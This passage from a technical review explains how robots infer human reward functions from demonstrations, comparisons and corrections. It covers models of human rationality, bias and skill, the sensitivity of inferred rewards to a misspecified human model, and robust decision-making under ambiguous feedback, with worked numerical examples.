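People can also limit their own options without noticing. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the square marked "goal", because a goal is usually where a route ends. The robot treated that square as one feature among several and assumed that she had rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. This small misunderstanding produced a regret of 0.666.

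#### A long list or a short one

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. *I Know What You Meant* recommends the opposite, based on the worst case when a person always picks her best available option. If the robot's list of her options is too long, it may include one she didn't have that would have served her goal better, so the robot rules that goal out and becomes certain of a wrong one. If the list is too short, at worst it contains only what she did, so every goal explains her choice equally well and the robot keeps its prior.

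The two recommendations suit different people. Extra options did no harm on average when the person could show the best behaviour, but the novice can't, so a long list puts her in B2. The papers' results on confidence also differ. In the lava simulations, robots with a long list in classes A2 and B2 tended to be underconfident, whereas according to the proof in *I Know What You Meant* they are overconfident. That proof assumes a person who never errs, which may explain some of the difference.

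A person demonstrating a task is trying to do well, so she will rarely show the robot her worse options, even over many demonstrations. If she can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that she flips it at least once in 50 demonstrations. *I Know What You Meant* therefore generates alternatives from each demonstration. Some add small random errors, some use fewer joystick commands, and some hold the commands steadier. These easier movements usually spill more coffee, so the robot can infer that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

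Ten students tested this with a joystick that could not fully control a seven-jointed arm. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. A robot that assumed the students could demonstrate any movement learned to copy what they had shown. A second robot, which compared their demonstrations with easier ones, learned more accurate weights and moved almost optimally, and the students rated it higher (p < 0.01). But an expert who tilts the cup on purpose could mislead this second robot, because the easier versions of her movement might tilt the cup further.

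### Whether the person is teaching

Someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee around a laptop may just be getting the coffee across the table, or may be exaggerating the detour to teach the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls the first person literal and the second pedagogic. It also calls a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person the robot assumes is guiding it.

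In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that grass is allowed, then sees somebody on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers that probability to one third, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it to zero.

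Either robot can be wrong about the person, but the errors have different effects. If grass is allowed and the person is literal, half of her walks will make the pedagogic robot certain, wrongly, that grass is forbidden. If grass is forbidden and the person is pedagogic, the literal robot learns too slowly, but each further walk on the pavement brings it closer to the truth.

Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the literal and pedagogic robot, and U the payoff that a pair shares, such as the accuracy of the robot's conclusion. Then

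U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each step follows from a definition:

1. R₁ is the best possible response to H₁, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic person.
2. H₁ adapts her behaviour to teach R₀, so R₀ does at least as well with her as with H₀.
3. R₀ is the best possible response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with a literal person.

The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it also does better on average, because the theorem doesn't specify how far apart the payoffs are. If the four payoffs were 10, 5, 4 and 3, and half of all people were pedagogic, the pedagogic robot would average 6.5 and the literal robot 4.5.

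The experiment favoured the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. The robots learned from demonstrations by 60 people, who crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the person two points. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them, and tended to visit several safe colours or loop over safe tiles. The literal robot identified the right colours more often with both groups, although its lead was not statistically significant with the group that was trying to teach.

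Part of the explanation is that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

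A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately doesn't necessarily help a robot infer their goals. When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model that mixed both kinds of behaviour, it did no better. They explain how this can happen using an example with two goals and three behaviours, where one behaviour fits both goals and each of the others fits only one. Across nine observations, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as a second model does, yet it gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the second. The first model is better at predicting behaviour that already reveals the goal, but worse at inferring the goal from the ambiguous behaviour. Designers should therefore test a human model by how well the robot recovers known goals when using it.

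### Predictable mistakes

Many human errors follow a pattern, and *Human irrationality* describes several of these patterns as changes to one equation. The Bellman equation defines how a perfectly rational person values a situation s:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

She considers each action a, the probability that it leads to each next situation s′, the reward r for getting there, and the value of what can follow. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Changing one part of the equation produces a bias:

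| Part of the equation | Bias that results from changing it |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Random errors, as in the Boltzmann-rational model |
| The probabilities | Optimism, pessimism or an exaggerated sense of control |
| The reward | Stronger reactions to losses than to gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | Attention only to the most intense moment |
| γ, or the number of steps planned | Short-sightedness |

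A robot that knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more from her than from somebody perfectly rational. One of the paper's examples is a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards. People sometimes slip sideways, and anyone who falls into a hole loses 10 points. One reward is worth 4, and the robot doesn't know whether the other is worth 1 or nothing. A rational person detours around a hole towards the larger reward in both cases, so the robot can't learn the smaller reward's value from her route. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not otherwise, so the robot can infer its value from where she goes.

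The same behaviour misleads a robot that assumes Boltzmann-rationality. Suppose a person plans at most four steps ahead and the larger reward is farther away than that. She walks to the smaller one because she hasn't considered the other, but the robot assumes that she weighed both and infers that the smaller reward can't be worth much less. If we ignore the ice and treat her walk as a single choice with β = 1, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.05 under the true rewards of 4 and 1, and 0.5 under equal rewards. One walk therefore multiplies the odds of equal rewards over the true ones by about ten.

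A simulation of a car merging into traffic shows how much information a known bias can add. The simulated driver had one of four possible preferences, and the robot knew how far ahead the driver planned. Observing a driver who planned three steps ahead gave the robot about half the information it needed to identify the preference, while observing one who planned seven steps ahead gave it almost none. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever the preference, but the short-sighted driver left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough.

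Even random errors can help a robot learn how strong people's preferences are. Suppose two people give distance from a laptop weights of 1 and 3. If they never err, both always choose the path farther from the laptop, so the robot can't tell them apart. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they choose a path that is one unit farther 73% and 95% of the time, respectively, and after enough choices the robot can infer how much each of them cares about the distance.

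Modelling a person's bias can help a robot even when the model is inexact. In many of the simulations, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. A robot that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better. But each simulated person had a single, consistent bias, while real people have a mix of several, and *Human irrationality* does not offer a practical way to identify a given person's biases.

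Adjusting β is a cruder remedy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* estimated β from simulated people pursuing known goals, then used it to learn unknown ones. Compared with a default of β = 1, this improved learning from people who were short-sighted or attended only to intense moments, though often by less than the correct model of the bias would have. It did not help with optimists, because how random an optimist seems depends on her goal, and a β estimated on one goal therefore doesn't carry over well to another.

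### How skilled the person is

Skill varies from person to person, and a single β for everybody treats a novice's slips as choices. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, estimate skill and preferences together:

P(w, β | D) ∝ P(D | w, β) × P(w) × P(β)

(Their β is the inverse of the one here, so low values mean high skill.) Choices alone can't separate β from the size of the weights, so the researchers make the weights add up to one. β then measures only how consistently the person acts on her preferences.

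For example, a robot might consider two sets of weights, one with 0.9 on laptop distance and 0.1 on keeping the cup low, and the other with these reversed. It might also consider two kinds of people, an expert with β = 10 and a novice with β = 1. A novice who cares mostly about the laptop makes ten choices between a path one unit farther from the laptop and a path one unit lower, and happens to choose the lower path six times. A robot that assumes she is an expert puts the probability that she cares mostly about the laptop at about one in nine million. A robot that estimates both the weights and β infers that she is a novice, because an expert would almost never be this inconsistent. It puts the same probability at 17%, which a few more choices can correct.

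Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested the method with simulated people steering a mobile robot through areas with different traffic rules. When the robot used a fixed, wrong assumption about skill, its regret was about 100 times larger than with joint estimation. The researchers chose badly wrong fixed values, for instance treating a novice as an expert, so a moderate error would probably increase regret less. About five demonstrations were enough to tell whether somebody had high, medium or low skill, and about 15 gave good estimates of the preferences. When neither the true preferences nor the true skill was among the robot's hypotheses, regret was about six times larger than when both were.

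The researchers also analysed one recorded drive from each of six real people, who had drawn preferred roads and forbidden areas on a warehouse plan and then steered a simulated robot through it. For one person judged a novice, the inferred preferences produced a route of 110 steps that never broke the road rules, while her own had taken 176 steps and broken them 40 times. But the inferred preferences gave no weight to the forbidden areas, which she had drawn herself and never entered. The researchers had no record of the drivers' true preferences, so they couldn't check this result.

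A person can also be skilled at one part of a task and clumsy at another. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each person's skill separately for different situations while the robot learns to imitate. Their method beat other methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot tasks and chess, by 7% on average. Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, jointly estimate the reward and the reliability of each person who answers preference queries.

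People's skill also depends on the kind of teaching. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, seven people taught a robot in a grid world with slippery controls, which made demonstrations hard but left comparisons easy. Estimating β separately for each kind of teaching improved learning from demonstrations and made little difference to learning from comparisons. It helped most when the robot could choose what to ask for, because a robot that overestimates people's skill at demonstrating will request demonstrations when a comparison would be more informative. In simulations, the robot learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations whenever people were very error-prone, even when β was the same for both. A demonstration can go wrong in many ways that reveal nothing, whereas a comparison limits the person to two informative options.

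### How the robot's own behaviour changes corrections

A person's reliability as a teacher also depends on the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Yale University asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm to correct it. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the others. Its movements were direct, legible (exaggerated to make the destination obvious) or misleading at first. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan.

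The researchers expected people to trust a competent arm and let its mistakes pass. They found the reverse:

| | Competent arm | Incompetent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

People also stepped in earlier with the competent arm. When its movements were legible, they intervened with an average of 16% of its planned path remaining, compared with 4% for the incompetent arm. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Legible movement did not detectably improve people's judgement of when to intervene.

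These habits matter to a robot that treats silence as approval. The incompetent arm was going to fail in 48 of its 64 attempts. People left alone about 5 of those failures and nearly all of the 16 successes, so about a quarter of the movements they left alone were failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent arm. The paper reports 4.1% for the incompetent arm and 7.1% for the competent one, and advises designers to be warier of silence when the robot is competent. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the error rates in the table, which support the opposite advice.

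Learning methods often assume that people balance effort against precision, and the check for missing features described earlier relies on a similar assumption about effort. The Yale results only weakly support the assumption about precision. Corrections that took more effort were somewhat more precise, but the link was weaker for an incompetent arm with legible movements than for one with direct movements (p = 0.0075). Wang and colleagues recommend that an incompetent robot learn mainly from the correction itself and give less weight to the movement the person tolerated beforehand. Each condition had only ten people, and some of the analyses treated every correction as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

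### Choosing an assumption when the truth is unknown

If a designer can't tell which assumption is true, it is usually safer to choose one that, if wrong, would leave the robot unsure rather than confident in a mistake. For β, the safer choice is a low value, because at a high one a single slip can nearly rule out the truth, as in the laptop example. If the person makes no slips, a low value is wrong too, but it does less harm. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves that when the person's choice is the best one, the true weights remain among the best explanations at any β.

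The same reasoning favours the literal assumption, unless there is good evidence that people are teaching and that the pedagogic model describes how they teach. When defining the choice set, the designer has to consider who will guide the arm. A long list of options suits an expert with good controls, while a short list built from the person's own movements suits a novice or someone whose disability limits what she can demonstrate. If people are known to plan short-sightedly in a task, even a rough model of that bias is probably better than none.

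A brief test can replace some of this guesswork. The designer could ask a new owner to hold the cup as level as she can while moving it across the table. Because the designer knows the goal, her attempts show what she can demonstrate and give a first estimate of β for demonstrations.

A very low β or a very short list is cautious, but the robot then learns little from each demonstration. If the owner struggles with the controls, the robot should ask her to compare two movements instead of demonstrating one. It then knows what her options were, as long as she looked at both.

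## How much an error in the human model costs

Any model of human behavior that a designer gives a robot will be somewhat wrong, because nobody knows exactly how people act. Researchers have proved that a tiny error in the model can make the learned reward very wrong, but also that under certain conditions it can't. When those conditions hold, designers can accept a small error and improve the model over time.

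### A nearly perfect model and a very wrong reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a result of each kind. Their robot picks the reward weights that make the person's demonstrated actions most probable under its human model. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts she will act, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true weights.

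Their negative theorem applies when actions vary continuously, as the height of an arm does. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation but whose true weights are far from the inferred ones. The squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible. Each demonstrated action is the one this person is most likely to take, so unlucky data does not explain the error.

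In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A weight near 0 means she likes low numbers, and a weight near 1 means she likes high ones. Her weight is near 0, but she is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a minute interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so her overall behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts for a weight near 0. When the robot sees her pick 1, it doesn't allow for this quirk and infers a weight near 1. The general proof puts such an interval around every action in the data.

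Hong and colleagues concede that such a person is unlikely to exist. Somebody would have to design her quirk after seeing the demonstrations, and she would almost never repeat them or do anything similar. The construction also needs continuous actions. When a person picks one of two trajectories, the distribution of answers can't contain a narrow spike, and a small divergence keeps the probability of each answer close to the predicted one. The theorem shows that a guarantee needs some assumption about people, but it gives no reason to expect disaster in practice.

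### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong and colleagues propose assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward weight, must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, so the curve has at most one peak. If raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better.

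Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the weights is limited:

E[‖ŵ − w‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here w is the true set of weights, ŵ is the inferred set, and D is the average divergence between true and assumed behaviour in the situations the person actually gets into. With plenty of data, the reasoning takes three steps:

1. The robot moves from w to ŵ only because ŵ explains the person's behaviour better under its model.
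2. No model can predict her behaviour better, on average, than her own true probabilities do. The improvement in fit is therefore at most D.
3. Because the curve bends by at least c, moving a distance d away from the best-fitting weights worsens the fit by at least cd²/2. So cd²/2 can't exceed D.

In the laptop example, suppose that a person's true weight is 2 and that the robot assumes β = 1 when her β is really lower. The robot considers weights from 0 to 2 and asks about paths that differ by one unit of distance. With unlimited answers, the formula gives:

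| Her true β | Divergence D | Limit on squared error | Actual squared error | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0023 | 0.047 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 3.4 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The limit is close to the truth when the model is nearly right, but it depends heavily on c. If the robot considers weights from 0 to 10, c falls to about 0.00005, because at the highest weights the person picks the farther path almost every time, and her answers hardly distinguish a weight of 9 from a weight of 10. The limit in the middle row then rises to about 450, although no squared error can exceed 100.

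Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on D itself for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world responds to actions. These limits grow in proportion to the bias but are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 for the robot's model and 0.97 for the person, the upper limit is 500.

Log-concavity can fail even for sensible people. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up from the centre is best when the weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Weights of 2 and 8 explain a step upwards equally well, so a tiny error in the model could switch the robot's estimate from one to the other. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the guarantee where log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

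### Tests in simulation and with ten people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether small errors in modeling people's natural biases lead to small or large errors in the inferred reward. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of slipping. The robot had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In every grid, small errors in the robot's model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward, and the reward error grew less than proportionally to the model error.

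The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the position of the pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their thrusters or were still learning to fly.

For the last test, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single program to imitate all ten, then gave the robot a series of human models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the human model got closer to the imitation.

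This is encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. The robot had only one number to infer each time, so it could not confuse one feature with another. And in the last test, each improvement to the human model moved it straight towards the right answer, whereas a designer who corrects one bias may leave another untouched.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Even with a perfect human model, the robot may be unable to tell which reward is the true one, just as it couldn't tell apart the two people who never err and always choose the path farther from the laptop. Researchers call this ambiguity, or partial identifiability. The true reward fits the data, but so do others, and the robot may pick one of those. If the human model is misspecified, the true reward may not fit the data, so the robot can rule it out by mistake.

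Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity three common human models leave:

- **Optimality** assumes that the person always takes a best action.
- **Boltzmann-rationality** is the model used so far.
- **Maximum causal entropy** assumes that she maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions varied. She might prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because the direct route is less sensitive to mistakes.

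If the person fits the model and the data are unlimited, a robot using any of the three models can learn which behaviour is best in the place where it was taught. With the second or third model, it can also learn how all the other behaviours rank, which it usually can't with the first, optimality. The ranking matters when the best behaviour is unavailable, for instance because a chair blocks the arm's path.

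Skalse and Abate then ask which errors in each model leave these conclusions intact:

| Human model | Errors that leave the best behaviour intact | Errors that leave the whole ranking intact |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong size of bonus, and some others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong size of bonus only |

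A robot that assumes a person acts optimally adopts her mistakes as goals. Assuming Boltzmann-rationality works for a much wider range of people, including someone who acts at random one time in ten and otherwise does the best thing. A wrong β doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies all the weights by the same number. The robot in the earlier table that inferred 1.6 instead of 2 would behave perfectly if laptop distance were the only feature.

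These results assume that the reward can give any number of points to any step, so the robot can fit whatever the person does. A robot that can adjust only a few weights has less freedom, and may fit a wrong model to the data by distorting the balance between features.

### Measuring the error by behaviour

The example with 1.6 and 2 also shows why the distance between weights can be misleading. Weights of 1 and 100 on a single feature produce the same behaviour, but changing the weight from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses whether the arm moves towards the laptop or away from it.

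*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses STARC distance to measure how much two reward functions differ. The measure removes from each reward whatever doesn't affect the ranking of behaviours, rescales both rewards to the same size, and takes half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all behaviours identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small STARC distance guarantees low regret, which means that a robot loses little by following one reward when the other is true.

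By STARC distance, no human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is safe against every small error. With β = 1, a person with a weight of 0.01 picks the farther of two paths 50.25% of the time, and one with a weight of −0.01 picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore make the robot confuse two opposite goals. STARC distance overstates the harm here because it ignores how strongly people care. Someone with a weight of 0.01 loses very little if the arm passes on the wrong side.

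The results on discounting are more troubling. Suppose the arm can carry a cup straight to the table or stop at a shelf on the way, and two owners both discount the future by a factor of 0.94 per step. They have the same reward, except that the second owner's adds 940 points for reaching the shelf and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For her, these changes cancel out, because 940 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 0. The two owners therefore behave identically, and the robot infers the same reward for both. But a robot that plans with a factor of 0.95 values the changes at 940 − 0.95 × 1,000 = −10. The best route can then differ between the two rewards, in which case the robot must be wrong about at least one owner. Larger changes would make the difference in value arbitrarily large.

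Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor or in the model of how actions change the world, however small, can put the learned reward at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true reward. They conclude that learning rewards from demonstrations is highly sensitive to misspecification and that people should examine the learned rewards carefully before using them.

However, few owners would give 940 points for reaching a shelf and take away 1,000 for leaving it. A robot whose reward depends only on a few distances and angles can't represent most such patterns. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them. A short feature list may therefore protect the robot from this kind of error but make it more likely that a feature the owner cares about is missing.

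### Why the two answers differ

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they concern different things:

| | Positive theorem of Hong and colleagues | Negative results of Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Distance between weights | Difference in the ranking of behaviours |
| Cases covered | The average over demonstrations, for one true reward | The worst case over all possible rewards |
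| Rewards that fit the data best | Exactly one | Often many |
| Assumption about people | Strong log-concavity | Very little |

Skalse and Abate criticise the first approach because real data seldom identify a single reward, and because Hong and colleagues don't establish how often log-concavity holds. Both criticisms are fair, but a worst case over all possible rewards includes many that no person has. Skalse and Abate note that if a guarantee covers a restricted set of likely rewards, and the robot also searches within that set, the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true reward. For a coffee-carrying arm with a few well-chosen features, Hong and colleagues' experiments are probably the better guide to what usually happens, while the negative results show what could go wrong if the features or the room changed.

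### A small error in a new room

Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward weights because they don't know where the robot will work. In some environments a small disagreement about the reward leads to a large loss, so no limit on the loss can hold for all environments.

Suppose a person gives distance from herself a weight of 3 and distance from the laptop a weight of 1. The robot repeatedly asks her to choose between two paths that differ by one unit in only one of these features, and it assumes her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. She follows that model nine times in ten and answers at random otherwise. She picks the path farther from herself 90.7% of the time instead of 95.3%, and the path farther from the laptop 70.8% of the time instead of 73.1%. With unlimited answers, the robot infers weights of 2.28 and 0.89. It ranks the features correctly, but the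 ratio between their weights is 2.6 instead of 3.

Now the robot has to choose between path A, which passes farther from her, and path B, which passes farther from the laptop:

| Room | Extra distance on A / B | True reward of A / B | Learned reward of A / B | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it learned | 1 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 2.3 / 1.8 | A (right) |
| New room | 1 / 2.8 | 3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 2.5 | B (wrong) |
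| New room, ten times as large | 10 / 28 | 30 / 28 | 22.8 / 24.8 | B (wrong) |

The weights are the same in all three rooms. The error has no effect in the first room, but it causes a loss of 0.2 points in the second and 2 points in the third.

Ambiguity about the reward can also become harmful in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that with any of the three human models, even one that is exactly right, the learned reward may fail when actions have different effects. In one of their examples, a person on a slippery grid who tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for each of those moves. Another gives −1, 3 and 1 points respectively, which also averages 1. The two rewards are similarly matched in the other directions, so nobody watching the person on this grid could tell them apart. On a dry grid, where she always moves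 right when she tries to, the first reward gives 1 point for going right and the second gives −1.

This example works because the points depend on where a step happens to end. If they depended only on the direction the person chose, the two rewards would be identical. Other researchers have found conditions under which a reward does carry over:

- Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward must be known up to an added constant if it is to work under any new effects of actions and any new safety limits.
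- *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that demonstrations from two experts are enough if their environments respond to actions in sufficiently different ways. With one expert, the reward still carries over to small changes.
- *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a robot that has learned in two environments and must work in a particular third. The reward carries over if watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing new about it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, likewise reports that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee transfer without identifying the reward completely.

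These guarantees assume that the demonstrators fit the human model. They also cover only new effects of actions, but a home can change in other ways, such as by gaining new objects. *GIFT* (2026) points out that a learned reward may respond unpredictably to objects that were absent during teaching. For example, a robot taught with a laptop on the table has no evidence about how to treat a hearing aid there.

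### What a designer can check

The simplest check is to learn the reward again with other plausible human models and compare what the robot does. In the example above, a model that allows for random answers one time in ten recovers the ratio of 3 to 1, and the robot's choice in the new room changes from B to A. This tells the designer that the decision depends on an assumption about the owner's mistakes. If the choice stays the same under every plausible model, the exact model matters less. The comparison should cover the rooms where the robot will work, since every model may lead to the same choice in the room where it learned.

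Plotting how well each weight explains the teaching also takes little effort. If the plot has two separate peaks, log-concavity fails and the positive theorem doesn't apply. A long flat stretch means c is small and the data do little to determine that weight.

A test with a known goal, like the one with the level cup, can also show how far the human model is off. The designer can use the results to fit a human model, or to train a system that goes directly from behaviour to reward, according to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). Partial knowledge of the goal can be enough. In one study that the paper cites, researchers estimated people's driving skill knowing only that hitting obstacles is bad. Many methods for modelling people's mistakes assume that behaviour stays the same over time, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), so the designer may need to repeat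 the calibration when behaviour changes, for example while an owner is still learning to guide the arm.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show how to calculate the possible loss when feedback is ambiguous. They collect all the rewards that fit the feedback into a "feasible set". Most existing methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead calculate the most the robot could lose with each option under any reward in the set, and choose the option for which this loss is smallest.

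Suppose the teaching shows only that the weight on distance from the person is between 2 and 4, while the weight on laptop distance is 1. In the new room, path C is a compromise that passes 0.6 units farther from her and 1.4 units farther from the laptop:

| Path | Loss if her weight is 2 | Loss if her weight is 4 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

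Path C is the robust choice, and its largest loss, 0.2, measures how inadequate the teaching is for this job. If that loss is acceptable, the robot doesn't need to know the exact weight; otherwise, the designer should collect more feedback before letting the robot carry coffee there. The calculation can be hard for complicated tasks, and Lazzati and Metelli provide an efficient algorithm only for estimating how much better one behaviour is than another.

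If the human model that defines the feasible set is wrong, the true reward may lie outside the set, and the real loss may be larger than the calculated one. A designer can widen the set by assuming less about the person, for example that her demonstration comes within a stated margin of the best possible one instead of matching it exactly. The largest calculated loss will usually rise, and the designer can see how much of the robot's apparent certainty came from the stricter assumption.

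## Finding what the teaching left out and asking about it

If the largest possible loss is too high for a job, the robot needs more feedback, and some kinds will help far more than others. When a feature is underspecified rather than missing from the list, the robot can name what it needs to learn, as long as it can work out which feature was neglected in the teaching.

### Not caring or not attending

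When a teacher's demonstrations pass the laptop at varying distances, she may not care about it or may not have attended to it. The formula in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient, shows why the robot can't tell which:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(ξ))

Attention (β₁) and weight (w₁) appear only as a product, and the product is all that the demonstrations can reveal.

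Suppose the arm can pass the laptop at a distance of one, two or three units. One teacher attends fully (β = 1) but hardly cares (w = 0.2). Another cares a lot (w = 2) but hardly attends (β = 0.1). The product is 0.2 for both:

| Teacher | One unit | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly cares, attends fully | 26.9% | 32.9% | 40.2% |
| Cares a lot, hardly attends | 26.9% | 32.9% | 40.2% |
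| Cares a lot, attends fully | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |

A thousand more demonstrations from the first two teachers would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues separated a single β from the weights by requiring the weights to add up to one. That doesn't work when every feature has its own β, because more attention to a feature can always make up for a lower weight on it.

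The two teachers do behave differently if somebody asks both of them to pay attention to the laptop. The first carries on as before, while the second behaves as in the last row.

### Finding the neglected feature

The robot can't observe attention, but it can measure how much each feature varied, and people who are trying to control a feature tend to keep it steady. Merker and colleagues use this in a procedure called ASQ (Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying):

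1. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.
2. The robot calculates the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with what is typical when people attend to that feature and when they don't.
4. It calculates the probability of every possible combination of neglected features and picks the likeliest.
5. It tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
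6. It learns the weights from the old and new demonstrations together, assuming different attention in each set.

A spread of 8 cm may be large for one feature and small for another, so step 3 accounts for what is typical of each. To find the typical spreads, the researchers simulate teachers who attend to every possible combination of features, and record how much each feature varies over ten demonstrations.

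Suppose that the laptop distance has a standard deviation of 5 cm when simulated teachers attend to it and 10 cm when they don't. If ten real demonstrations have a standard deviation of 8 cm, they are about 11 times as likely to come from someone who ignored the laptop. Suppose also that the cup's tilt varied so little that the evidence favours attention by 20 to 1. If all four combinations were equally likely beforehand, the robot concludes:

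| Neglected features | Relative likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance only | 11 × 20 = 220 | 87% |
| Neither | 1 × 20 = 20 | 8% |
| Both | 11 × 1 = 11 | 4% |
| Tilt only | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.4% |

Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the features vary independently. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't. For example, a path that swings away from the laptop may swing towards a person. Variance can also mislead as a sign of neglect. If a shelf forces every path to pass the laptop at nearly the same distance, the small variance will look like careful teaching, although the teacher had no choice.

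In step 6, the robot assumes that the teacher neglected the flagged feature in the first set of demonstrations and focused mainly on it in the second. Without this assumption, it would treat a carelessly held cup in the new demonstrations as a sign that she cares less about spills.

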